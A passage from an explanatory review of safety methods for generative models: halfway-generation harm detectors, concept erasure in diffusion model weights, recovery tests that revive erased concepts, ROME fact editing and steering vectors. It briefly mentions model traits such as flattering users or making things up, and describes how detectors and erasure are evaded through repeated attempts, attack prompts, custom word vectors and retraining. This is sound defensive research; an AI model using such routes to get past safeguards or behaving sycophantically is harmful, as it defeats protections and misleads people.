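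Cassano and colleagues also tested removing nudity on I2P. With one feature, SAEmnesia's multiplier reduced the number of exposed body parts detected from 743 to 47, but 98 percent of the edited images had artifacts. Patch replacement lowered the count to 27, though 39.7 percent of the images still had artifacts. It also left SAEmnesia vulnerable to adversarial prompts. After an attack on objects, unlearning accuracy was about 57 percent with either edit.

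### Why detection is easier

A detector needs only one reliable sign of a concept, while an edit meant to remove the concept has to suppress everything the later layers could use to draw it. *SAEmnesia* describes how concepts often split across many features. If five features carried information about horses, a detector could use any one of them, but suppressing one would leave the other four. The part of the activation that the autoencoder cannot rebuild may also contain information about horses, and SAeUron adds that part back after the edit.

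Splitting cannot be the whole explanation, because SAEmnesia ties each concept to one feature and still produces artifacts. A second reason is that a detector can tolerate imprecise features. It only checks whether a number is above a threshold, so a modest error in that number usually doesn't change the result. An edit passes the same error to the rest of the network, where later layers and denoising steps can amplify it.

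These results are evidence against multiplying features by large negative numbers, not against editing in general. *SHIFT* restores each vector to its original length after steering, which prevents one of the two abnormalities that Cassano and colleagues measured. Patch replacement is also an edit, and it works better because its new values come from the network.

### Stopping an image halfway

A company that is willing to refuse requests does not need to edit latent features. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Alibaba that examines the compressed image partway through generation. It stops the process if it detects pornography, gore or one of five cartoon characters, such as Elsa or SpongeBob.

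A half-finished image is still noisy, so the software first estimates what the finished one will look like. The five generators in the test use flow matching, a form of diffusion that treats the noisy grid as a point on a straight line between pure noise z₀ and the clean grid z₁:

z_t = t z₁ + (1 − t) z₀

Here t rises from 0 to 1. The network predicts the velocity v = z₁ − z₀, and substituting this into the first equation gives an estimate of the clean grid:

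ẑ₁ = z_t + (1 − t)v

If a number in the grid is 0.4 at the halfway point and its predicted velocity is 0.6, the estimate is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The generator has already computed the velocity, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation. For one picture of SpongeBob, the scene was recognisable in the estimate by the third of nine steps, while the grid still looked like noise.

The detector is an ordinary image classifier with a new first layer that accepts the compressed grid. Wang and colleagues first trained it to reproduce the features that a normal classifier computes from the same photographs, then trained it on labelled estimates from each generator. The first stage needs no safety labels. On one generator, the detector reached about the same accuracy with 5,000 labelled prompts after this stage as with 20,000 without it.

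The table compares this detector, at the halfway point, with a classifier of the same design that sees the finished picture.

| Generator | Halfway: harmful images caught | Halfway: false alarms | Finished: harmful images caught | Finished: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 95.59% | 9.40% | 95.45% | 8.77% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 91.15% | 6.70% | 91.27% | 5.71% |
| InternVL-U | 90.94% | 7.82% | 93.41% | 7.30% |

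Waiting for the finished image therefore gains little. Stopping halfway skips 50 to 55.6 percent of the denoising steps, but only for requests the detector stops. Wang and colleagues counted steps and did not measure the time saved.

The same system also edits the word vectors of prompts that another classifier has marked as risky, before generation. This made between 30 and 68 percent of the originally harmful images safe, depending on the generator, which is well below the detector's rates. Editing is harder than detection because the system must still produce an image, whereas with detection it can refuse.

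The full InGuard system either refused or produced a safe image for 97.9 to 98.8 percent of test prompts, compared with 44 to 57 percent without protection. It blocked or altered 2.6 to 4.5 percent of harmless requests. This rate is lower than the detector's own false alarm rate, probably because it excludes risky prompts that happened to produce a safe image.

### Detecting harm earlier, or in many generators

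Some harmful requests can be recognised well before generation is half finished. Classifier-free guidance already runs the network with the prompt and with an empty prompt at each step. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) isolate the prompt's effect by taking the difference between the two sets of activations in a middle layer. For each channel, they record the mean and the root mean square of this difference over the whole image. If the difference is 3 in one half of the image and −3 in the other, the mean is 0 but the root mean square is 3, so the root mean square captures effects that cancel out in the mean.

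A linear classifier takes these numbers from steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 as input. It was trained on 144 examples of the harmful concept and 256 harmless ones. With the threshold set to give 5 percent false alarms, it caught an average of 92 to 96 percent of harmful prompts on five generators. Stopping after step 15 reduced the running time of a blocked request by 61 to 72 percent. Using step 5 alone, the classifier caught 88 percent of prompts for nudity and 85 percent of those for violence.

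Some results were weaker than the averages. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the classifier caught only 78 percent of the MMA-Diffusion attack prompts. It also wrongly flagged some harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, 5.27 percent of them on one generator and 8.25 percent on another, even after the team had adapted it with 200 such prompts.

Both systems need a separate detector for each generator, whereas *FlowGuard* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains one detector for many. For each generator, it fits a simple linear map that turns the compressed grid into a rough 128-by-128-pixel picture. Fitting the map can take as few as 100 examples. *FlowGuard* then blurs the picture to remove some of the noise and passes it to a shared classifier.

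At step 20 of 50, the classifier's F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.90 on the five generators used in training. F1 combines the share of harmful images caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. On four new generators, the scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. The classifier missed about a third of the harmful images from two of them, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, so a company that adds a new generator cannot assume that its old classifier will still work.

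### What a detector still misses

A detector covers only what its developers trained it to find, and InGuard was not trained to find hate or privacy violations. Detectors are also limited by their labels. A vision-language model labelled InGuard's training and test images, so InGuard's scores measure how well it reproduces that model's judgements. Wang and colleagues checked about 1,000 of the labels by hand and found more than 98 percent correct. Yang and colleagues used human labels for testing, but note that people disagree about borderline images.

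Small error rates also matter more in a large service than in a benchmark. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a detector catches 95 percent of them with a 5 percent false alarm rate. It stops 95 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones, so about five out of six refusals are mistakes. Even if each refusal saves two thirds of the computation for that request, the service saves only about 4 percent overall, mostly by refusing harmless requests.

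Retrying helps a user get past a detector, just as it helps against steering. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 40 percent of the time. Li and colleagues tested the detector on attack prompts that other researchers had written to defeat earlier safeguards. That is a useful test, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone adjusted a prompt until this detector missed it.

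As with guidance, anyone who has downloaded the model can delete the detector. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to use detection during training instead. A small network estimates from the predicted clean grid how unsafe the finished image will be, and training uses that score to change the generator.

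## Can a harmful concept be erased from a model's weights?

The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, which users could easily switch off. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and trained a new model, which took 150,000 GPU hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on the I2P prompts, the new model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

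Concept erasure methods change the weights of a trained model. They remove most of a concept from the pictures that ordinary prompts produce, but many of the edited models can still generate the concept when it is requested in another way.

### Training a model against its own predictions

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota and colleagues developed, needs only the name of the concept, such as "nudity", and no example images. It aims for a model that makes an image x less likely the more clearly x shows the concept c:

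P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

Here P(x) is the probability that the original model generates x, P(c|x) is the probability that x shows the concept, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the concept is nudity, η is 1, and P(c|x) is 0.9 for one image and 0.01 for another. The division multiplies the second image's probability, relative to the first's, by 90.

A diffusion model never computes these probabilities, but its predicted noise indicates which small changes to an image would make the image more or less probable. Bayes' rule replaces P(c|x) with a ratio of P(x|c) to P(x), and taking logarithms turns the ratios into subtractions. The result is a target for the predicted noise:

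target = ε*(x_t) − η(ε*(x_t, c) − ε*(x_t))

where ε* is the prediction of a frozen copy of the original model, x_t is the noisy image, and ε*(x_t) is the prediction without a prompt. The bracket is the same difference that classifier-free guidance uses, but with the opposite sign. If the frozen copy predicts 0.20 without a prompt and 0.30 for "nudity", the target at η = 1 is 0.10.

In each training step, the model being trained partly denoises an image of the concept, and the frozen copy then makes its two predictions for that image. The software adjusts the weights of the model being trained to reduce the squared difference between that model's prediction for c and the target. After 1,000 steps, the model steers away from the concept without any extra code.

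What the training erases depends on which layers it changes. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the model, and the other, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers. Gandikota and colleagues found that cross-attention helped to draw a car only when the prompt contained the word "car", while other layers helped regardless of the wording. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-x therefore affected mainly prompts that named him, while ESD-u also removed parts of his style from pictures in other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-u for nudity because many prompts produce it without mentioning it.

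On I2P, ESD-u with η = 1 reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, or by 83 percent. Raising η to 10 increased the reduction to 92 percent, which eliminated about half of the remaining cases. But it also did more damage to images of other things. A classifier's accuracy on pictures of ten ordinary objects fell by 34 percent, compared with 7 percent at η = 1.

Gandikota and colleagues also made ten models, each with one kind of object erased. On average, the classifier's recognition of the erased object fell from 78.2 to 12.6 percent, and its recognition of the other nine fell from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. Churches were the hardest to erase. The classifier still recognized them 54.2 percent of the time, because the edit often removed the crosses and left the building.

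Erasing an artist's style worked better. Thirteen people compared each picture with five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Other real works by the artist averaged 3.85, imitations from the original model 3.21, and pictures from ESD-x 1.12.

The paper claims that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The experiments do not support a claim this strong, because they included no attempt to bring back an erased concept.

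### Calculating the edit instead

ESD needs many rounds of training, whereas UCE, the method in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), calculates the new weights in less than a minute. UCE extends the idea from 2020 that a layer stores pairs of keys and values. David Bau co-authored both the ESD and UCE papers.

In a GAN, each key was the list of activations at one position of the image. In Stable Diffusion, each cross-attention layer multiplies a word's vector, c, by two matrices. For each matrix, c can serve as the key and the product as the value. (Research on attention also calls one of the two products a "key", in a different sense.) Because these steps are only matrix multiplications, a formula gives the best new matrix exactly, without the search that the GAN's more complicated layers required.

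The developer writes a list E of concepts to change, each with a new value v*, and a list P of concepts to keep. If W₀ is the original matrix, the new matrix W minimises

Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives a solution that one can write as

W = W₀ + Σ_E (vᵢ* − W₀cᵢ) cᵢᵀM⁻¹, where M = Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ

If E contains a single concept, this is a rank-one update. Its row vector points in the same direction as in the 2020 method if both methods protect the same keys. But the 2020 method collected those keys by running the generator, whereas a developer using UCE names them. The 2020 formula also makes the layer produce the new value exactly, while UCE weighs that goal against the others.

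The small memory from the earlier worked example shows the difference. It stores (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), each of which retrieves itself, and the developer wants (1, 0) to retrieve (0, 1) instead. With the other two on the list to keep, UCE gives

W = [[⅓, ⅓], [⅔, ⅔]]

With UCE, the erased key retrieves (⅓, ⅔), two thirds of the way to its new value, and each kept key's value shifts by a third of the intended change. The 2020 formula moved the erased key's value all the way and shifted each kept key's value by half of the intended change. UCE has a smaller total squared error (0.67 compared with 1), but it leaves a third of the old association in place.

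The calculation requires M to be invertible. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which extends UCE, describes an extra term in the objective that guarantees this.

The new value depends on the purpose of the edit. To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues give the artist's name the value of a general word such as "art". To erase nudity, they use the value of the empty prompt. To balance the genders shown for a profession, they add a little of the vectors for "male" and "female" to the profession's vector, generate test images, and adjust the amounts until the images are balanced.

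In the test of ten objects, the classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6 percent of UCE's images and the other objects in 79.8 percent, both better than ESD-u's results. UCE did worse on nudity, reducing detections on I2P by 49 percent, while ESD-u reduced them by 64 percent in the same test. This is to be expected, since UCE changes only cross-attention.

UCE can also erase many concepts at once, but erasing too many damages the model's ordinary images. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some of them and listed the rest as concepts to keep. Erasing 100 lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions only from 31.32 to 30.08 and left FID almost unchanged. Erasing 500 lowered the CLIP score to 21.06 and raised FID from 14.49 to 72.40, so the model no longer drew ordinary scenes properly. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs to retain a certain number of artists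 to draw well.

Later methods try to erase more concepts at once. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes MACE, which removes up to 100 concepts, and EMCID, which makes more than 1,000 changes together. MACE trains a small add-on for each concept, then merges the add-ons. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that this approach takes a lot of computation and does not work on generators that build an image piece by piece.

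### Leaving the kept concepts exactly as they were

UCE's formula limits changes to the concepts it is meant to keep, but doesn't rule them out. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues compare this to fitting a straight line through scattered points, where the best line may miss every point. They prove that if a kept concept overlaps with the erased one in a certain way, the kept concept's value must change by at least a fixed fraction of the change to the erased concept.

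Their method, published in 2026, requires the change to be exactly zero for every concept on the list to keep. It uses two projections. One finds a replacement c* for the erased concept c, by taking the combination of chosen safe concepts that lies closest to c. A close replacement keeps the edit small. The other removes from c everything that the kept concepts could produce in combination, which leaves a vector c⊥ at right angles to all of them. The edit is then

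W = W₀ + W₀(c* − c) c⊥ᵀ / ‖c⊥‖²

This is another rank-one update. Multiplying the second term by any kept concept gives zero, because c⊥ is at right angles to it.

Suppose the developer lists only (1, 1) as a concept to keep in the small memory. The part of (1, 0) at right angles to (1, 1), c⊥, is (0.5, −0.5), and the formula gives W = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. The erased key, (1, 0), now retrieves (0, 1), as intended, and (1, 1) still retrieves itself. But (0, 1), which the developer didn't list, now retrieves (1, 0), so its value has changed as much as the erased key's. If the developer lists both (1, 1) and (0, 1), c⊥ is zero and no edit is possible. For long lists, Zhang and colleagues keep only the main directions, which allows an edit but makes the protection approximate again.

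On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier recognised the erased object in 0.8 percent of images after this edit and in 7.8 percent after UCE. Accuracy on the other objects fell by 2.4 points with this edit and by 6.7 with UCE. Most of the gap in erasure comes from golf balls, which the classifier still recognised in 56 percent of images after UCE. For six of the ten objects, UCE reduced the rate to zero.

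On FLUX, Zhang and colleagues edited the layer that first turns words into vectors. Their method left the erased object in 1.0 percent of images and lowered accuracy on other objects by 0.6 points, compared with 23.9 percent and 2.2 points for UCE. Each edit took about seven seconds on Stable Diffusion. They tested only objects and artistic styles, so these figures do not show how well the method removes nudity or violence.

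### Training on the path the edited model takes

*OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem caused by the many steps a generator takes to make an image. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so an edit that works on partly denoised images from the original model may fail on the slightly different ones that the edited model produces, and the errors can add up. Zheng and colleagues therefore train the model on images from its own generation process, which they call on-policy training.

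The model starts from noise with a prompt c₁ that asks for the concept, such as a cat. At every step, a frozen copy of the original works out what it would do next from the same noisy image x_j if the prompt were a safe one, c₂, such as the same scene with a dog. Training minimises

Σ_j ½‖μ(x_j, c₁) − μ*(x_j, c₂)‖²

where μ is the trained model's next image and μ* the frozen copy's. On harmless prompts, both models receive the same text, which teaches the trained one to leave those pictures alone.

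ESD also trains on images from the model it is editing, so on-policy training cannot by itself explain an advantage over ESD. ESD's training target pushes the model away from a concept, while this method's target gives it a specific alternative to generate.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zheng and colleagues' method cut the share of I2P images with sexual content from 34.69 to 0.54 percent, compared with 8.16 percent for UCE and 1.29 percent for TRCE, the best earlier method. On four sets of attack prompts, their method left at most 1.99 percent, and FID on ordinary captions hardly changed. When they erased all seven I2P categories together, the share of images that Q16 flagged fell from 35.6 to 4.0 percent, and from 40.1 to 5.9 percent on violent prompts. MACE did about as well on violence, at 6.0 percent, but its images matched ordinary captions less closely.

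Zheng and colleagues also adapted ESD to Z-Image and erased all seven categories, which reduced the flagged share from 12.2 to 1.3 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for on-policy training. But the model with the adapted ESD largely stopped following its prompts, and its score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the objects the prompt asks for, fell from 61.21 to 14.48. On-policy training lowered the score only to 55.23.

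A developer may also need to erase more concepts after releasing a model. Zheng and colleagues erased ten everyday objects from Z-Image in ten successive updates. None of the objects appeared in the test images afterwards, and the model's GenEval score was 61.58, about the same as before.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

All these results come from prompting an edited model for the erased concept and checking that it doesn't appear in the image. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that this test is ambiguous. If the concept "dog" has been erased, a model prompted for a dog usually draws some other sensible picture, as an unedited model does when prompted with random letters. The edited model may no longer be able to draw dogs, or it may only have stopped connecting the word with them.

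They distinguish two ways in which erasure could work. "Guidance-based avoidance" redirects the prompt and may leave the model able to draw the concept. "Destruction-based removal" makes the model unlikely to produce images of the concept, however it is steered. Bau and Gandikota, who are among the authors, had worked on both ESD and UCE, so the study partly tests their own earlier methods.

The team applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides UCE and the two versions of ESD, they tested RECE, which repeats a UCE-style edit to remove what the previous round missed, and STEREO, which searches for prompts that still produce the concept and trains the model against them. The sixth method, gradient ascent, trains the model to become worse at drawing the concept. The last, Task Vector, trains the model to draw the concept more often and then changes the weights in the opposite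 direction.

Lu and colleagues used each method to remove ten objects, such as churches, parachutes and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They then ran several recovery tests, which check whether an edited model can still produce the concept from inputs other than ordinary prompts. They used classifiers to count how often the concept appeared.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Strongest recovery test | Finishing an image that the original model began | Accuracy on unrelated concepts |
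|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods appear to erase the concept. In the strongest recovery test, the concept returned in 71.2 percent of images for UCE, close to the unedited model's 78 percent with an ordinary prompt. The three methods with the highest recovery rates, UCE, ESD-x and RECE, change only the cross-attention layers. ESD-u, which changes the other layers, had about half the recovery rate of ESD-x and almost the same accuracy on unrelated concepts. This fits the idea that editing cross-attention mainly breaks the link between a word and its image.

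The three methods that best resisted this test also did the most damage to the model's handling of unrelated concepts. With STEREO, the erased concept reappeared in only 6.3 percent of images, but accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.8 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for UCE. Some of STEREO's resistance may therefore come from a general loss of ability, which would also make the model worse at drawing the erased concept.

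A recovery test might teach the model the concept again instead of finding what was left of it. The test recovered almost nothing after gradient ascent, which is some evidence against this. The evidence isn't conclusive, because that model was also badly damaged. A better control would be a model that had never seen the concept in training.

Results for the same method also varied between tests. STEREO's rate rose to 21.2 percent when the edited model finished an image that the original model had begun. Task Vector did well in both tests in the table, but a model edited with it could still fill in a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* when given the rest of the painting. With RECE, the concept returned in 58.2 percent of images in the strongest test but only 7.2 percent in a test based on attack prompts. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several kinds of test.

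They also looked at what each model generated in place of the concept. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one nearby substitute, while the two versions of ESD gave more varied images, similar to those the model generates without a prompt. This is consistent with the distinction, because a model that still follows the prompt towards a concept it can no longer generate should produce the closest thing it can, while a model whose prompt has lost its meaning could produce almost anything. Lu and colleagues treat the two mechanisms as a guide and note that some methods show signs of both.

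### Requests that are not text

People also give image generators pictures, either to teach the model a new subject or to have it edit an existing photograph. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested whether erasure survives such inputs. They removed ten kinds of animal and vehicle from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, a method that includes training against attack prompts. They then used an object detector to measure how often the erased animals and vehicles appeared.

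| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Custom word vectors, tester has the edited weights | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Custom word vectors, tester does not have them | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Starting noise derived from a picture of the concept | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The unedited model scored 96.1 percent on ordinary prompts, and access to the weights brought ESD and UCE almost back to that level. Without that access, erasure was weaker than it appeared on ordinary prompts but still removed more than half of the images, and Receler held up completely. A company can therefore expect these methods to work better if it keeps its weights private.

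The last row is weaker evidence that the concept remains in the model's weights, because the starting noise already contains information about the picture. It still shows that an erased model can fail as a safeguard in an image-editing tool, whether or not the concept remains in its weights. Weng and colleagues built a defence that finds the concept during generation and replaces that part of the image with fresh noise. The defence reduced the rates in the last row to between 35 and 54 percent, but, like a detector, it is not part of the weights.

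Retraining is another risk once a model is public. Weng and colleagues cite earlier research in which a small amount of further training revived erased concepts. Zheng and colleagues did not test retraining, reasoning that anyone who can retrain a released model can in principle restore what the developer removed. Their low rates on attack prompts therefore apply only to people who type prompts without retraining the model.

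### Damage to neighbouring concepts

An average over unrelated concepts can hide severe damage to a few. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, using 25 concepts in five groups, such as dog breeds, vehicles and musical instruments. They erased one concept at a time, generated 500 images of each of the others, and recorded how often a classifier still recognised them.

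Erasing a concept mostly harmed the model's ability to draw closely related ones. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, made the model worse at drawing other dogs but hardly affected most of the vehicles and instruments. Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. The model got worse at drawing oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) whichever concept the team erased. The original model had drawn these two correctly only about 60 percent of the time, which suggests that a developer should check the things a model already draws poorly.

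The choice of replacement also mattered. Replacing the English springer with a synonym did the least damage to other concepts, but the model often still generated the dog. Replacing it with the empty prompt or something unrelated, such as a vehicle, removed it but did more damage to other dogs. The team got the best balance with a closely related concept that wasn't a synonym, such as the Clumber spaniel. Bui and colleagues built a method that searches for such replacements automatically. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it did less damage to other objects than UCE, with a drop of 5.6 points instead of 6.7, but left slightly more of the erased objects.

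The concepts most closely related to a harmful one may be things that people want to draw. Bui and colleagues found that erasing "nudity" had little effect on most of the 25 concepts they tested, but none of the 25 is a person. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, argue that mapping "nudity" to the empty prompt, as ESD does, also disrupts "person". The empty prompt doesn't describe a scene, so the edited model may remove the figure and the layout along with the nudity.

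Their solution is to generate images of the concept and have an editing program produce a safe version of each one, for example by adding clothes while keeping the person and the background. They then use ESD's formula with the safe version in place of the empty prompt:

target = ε*(x_t, safe) − η(ε*(x_t, unsafe) − ε*(x_t, safe))

The model therefore learns to draw the same person with clothes on. The developer has to decide what the safe version should look like, which is easy for nudity but harder for hate or harassment. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in their own method and warn that a poor choice can teach the model an unnatural or biased replacement.

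### Concepts as broad as violence

Most of the evidence about recovering erased concepts concerns things with a clear name and a recognisable shape. Lu and colleagues tested only objects and artistic styles, and say that abstract ideas such as violence are outside the scope of their study. Violence has no single appearance, and whether a picture is violent may depend on how the people in it relate to one another.

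Broad concepts seem harder to erase. Of the ten concepts tested in M-ErasureBench, cars were the hardest to remove. With ordinary prompts, they still appeared in 59 percent of ESD's images, 44 percent of UCE's and 51 percent of Receler's. Weng and colleagues suggest that this is because cars vary so much in appearance. ESD also removed churches only partially, perhaps for a similar reason, since it erased crosses more easily than the many forms a church can take.

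The best result for erasing violence is the fall from 40.1 to 5.9 percent with on-policy training, but it covers only the I2P prompts. All four sets of attack prompts in that study ask for sexual content, so the study does not show whether an attack could still make the edited model draw violence.

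## Do the same methods make language models safer?

UCE and several later methods for erasing concepts from image generators use a formula close to the one that Bau and colleagues applied to GANs in 2020. They suggested at the end of that paper that people would also want to rewrite the rules inside language models such as GPT-3. Researchers have since used nearly the same formula to change facts in language models, and have steered the models by adding vectors to their activations. Both techniques change what a model writes, but they have been less convincing as safeguards, and a written instruction in the prompt often works better than steering.

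### Looking for a fact inside a transformer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studied how a language model completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end with "Seattle". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. Every layer adds to that vector the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately.

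To find out which of these steps retrieve the fact, the team used a method they call causal tracing, which runs the model three times on each sentence. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the normal run. If the model gave the right answer again, that vector must have carried information about the fact.

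They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the MLPs' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the sentence.

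### Rewriting the fact

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats part of an MLP as a memory of keys and values. An MLP multiplies its input x by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

output = W₂ σ(W₁x)

(This leaves out a step that rescales x.) The key is σ(W₁x) at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the output. To get a key that represents the Space Needle in any context, the software averages σ(W₁x) over 50 short random texts placed before the name.

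To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the software searches for an output vector that makes "Paris" the likely answer. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. The rank-one update from 2020 then writes this vector into W₂. Nothing nonlinear follows W₂ inside the MLP, so the formula gives the new weights exactly, as it does in UCE.

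Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, to test ROME. An edit succeeds if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. It should also work when the prompt is reworded, but not affect related subjects, such as other places in Seattle. The table shows results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL.

| Method | False answer preferred | Same, reworded prompts | True answer preferred for related subjects |
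|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Changes made by fine-tuning either spread to related subjects or failed to carry over to many reworded prompts. ROME largely avoided both problems. After a ROME edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie a medical researcher, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy and astrophysics. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME's text with text from the limited form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

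ROME changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. For example, changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" does not change its answer to a question about Seattle's famous landmark. Meng and colleagues developed ROME to study how models store knowledge, and they later built a version that makes many edits at once. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to a language model that is not a transformer, which is possible because any matrix can be treated as the kind of memory ROME edits.

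None of these edits removed dangerous knowledge, and the scores would not show whether one had. On reworded prompts, the false answer's probability exceeded the true one's by an average of 62.7 percentage points. Since the two probabilities cannot total more than 100 percent, the true answer's average probability was at most about 19 percent. That is a large change, but someone looking for a dangerous fact could ask the same question many times and might still get the true answer.

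### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

Causal tracing seemed to explain why ROME worked, because edits to the middle layers were the most successful on average. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this held for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They compared the strength of the tracing result at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there, for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly.

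The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. Many facts seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to layer 6 still changed them.

Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for a fact's location to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, a second model and a second dataset. They also tried erasing facts instead of replacing them, where location might matter more. Across all the kinds of edit, tracing explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation.

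They suggest this happens because information builds up over many layers, and an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit does not show that the old fact is gone. Similarly, an image generator that no longer draws a concept on request may still be able to draw it.

### Adding a vector while the model writes

Steering leaves the weights alone. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, describe the simplest way to make a steering vector for text. A developer collects some responses that express a concept and some that do not, runs the model on both sets, and records the activations h at one layer. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

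w = mean of h with the concept − mean of h without it

The software scales w to length one. While the model generates text, the software replaces h with h + αw at every token, where α sets the strength. *SHIFT* builds its nudity vector for FLUX in much the same way.

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) applies this method to character traits, such as a tendency to flatter users or to make things up. The contrasting examples come from instructing the model to show the trait or to avoid it. Developers can subtract the resulting vector while the model generates text. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning on data that might teach the model the trait, then remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to change the weights in that direction.

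### Steering compared with just asking

AxBench tests how well methods make a model include a given concept in its answers. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts and two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they had 144 example responses, half of which expressed it. Another language model then graded the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they contained the concept, addressed the user's instruction and read fluently.

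The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a low grade reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any grade makes the overall score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in existing text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

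| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
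| Linear classifier's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

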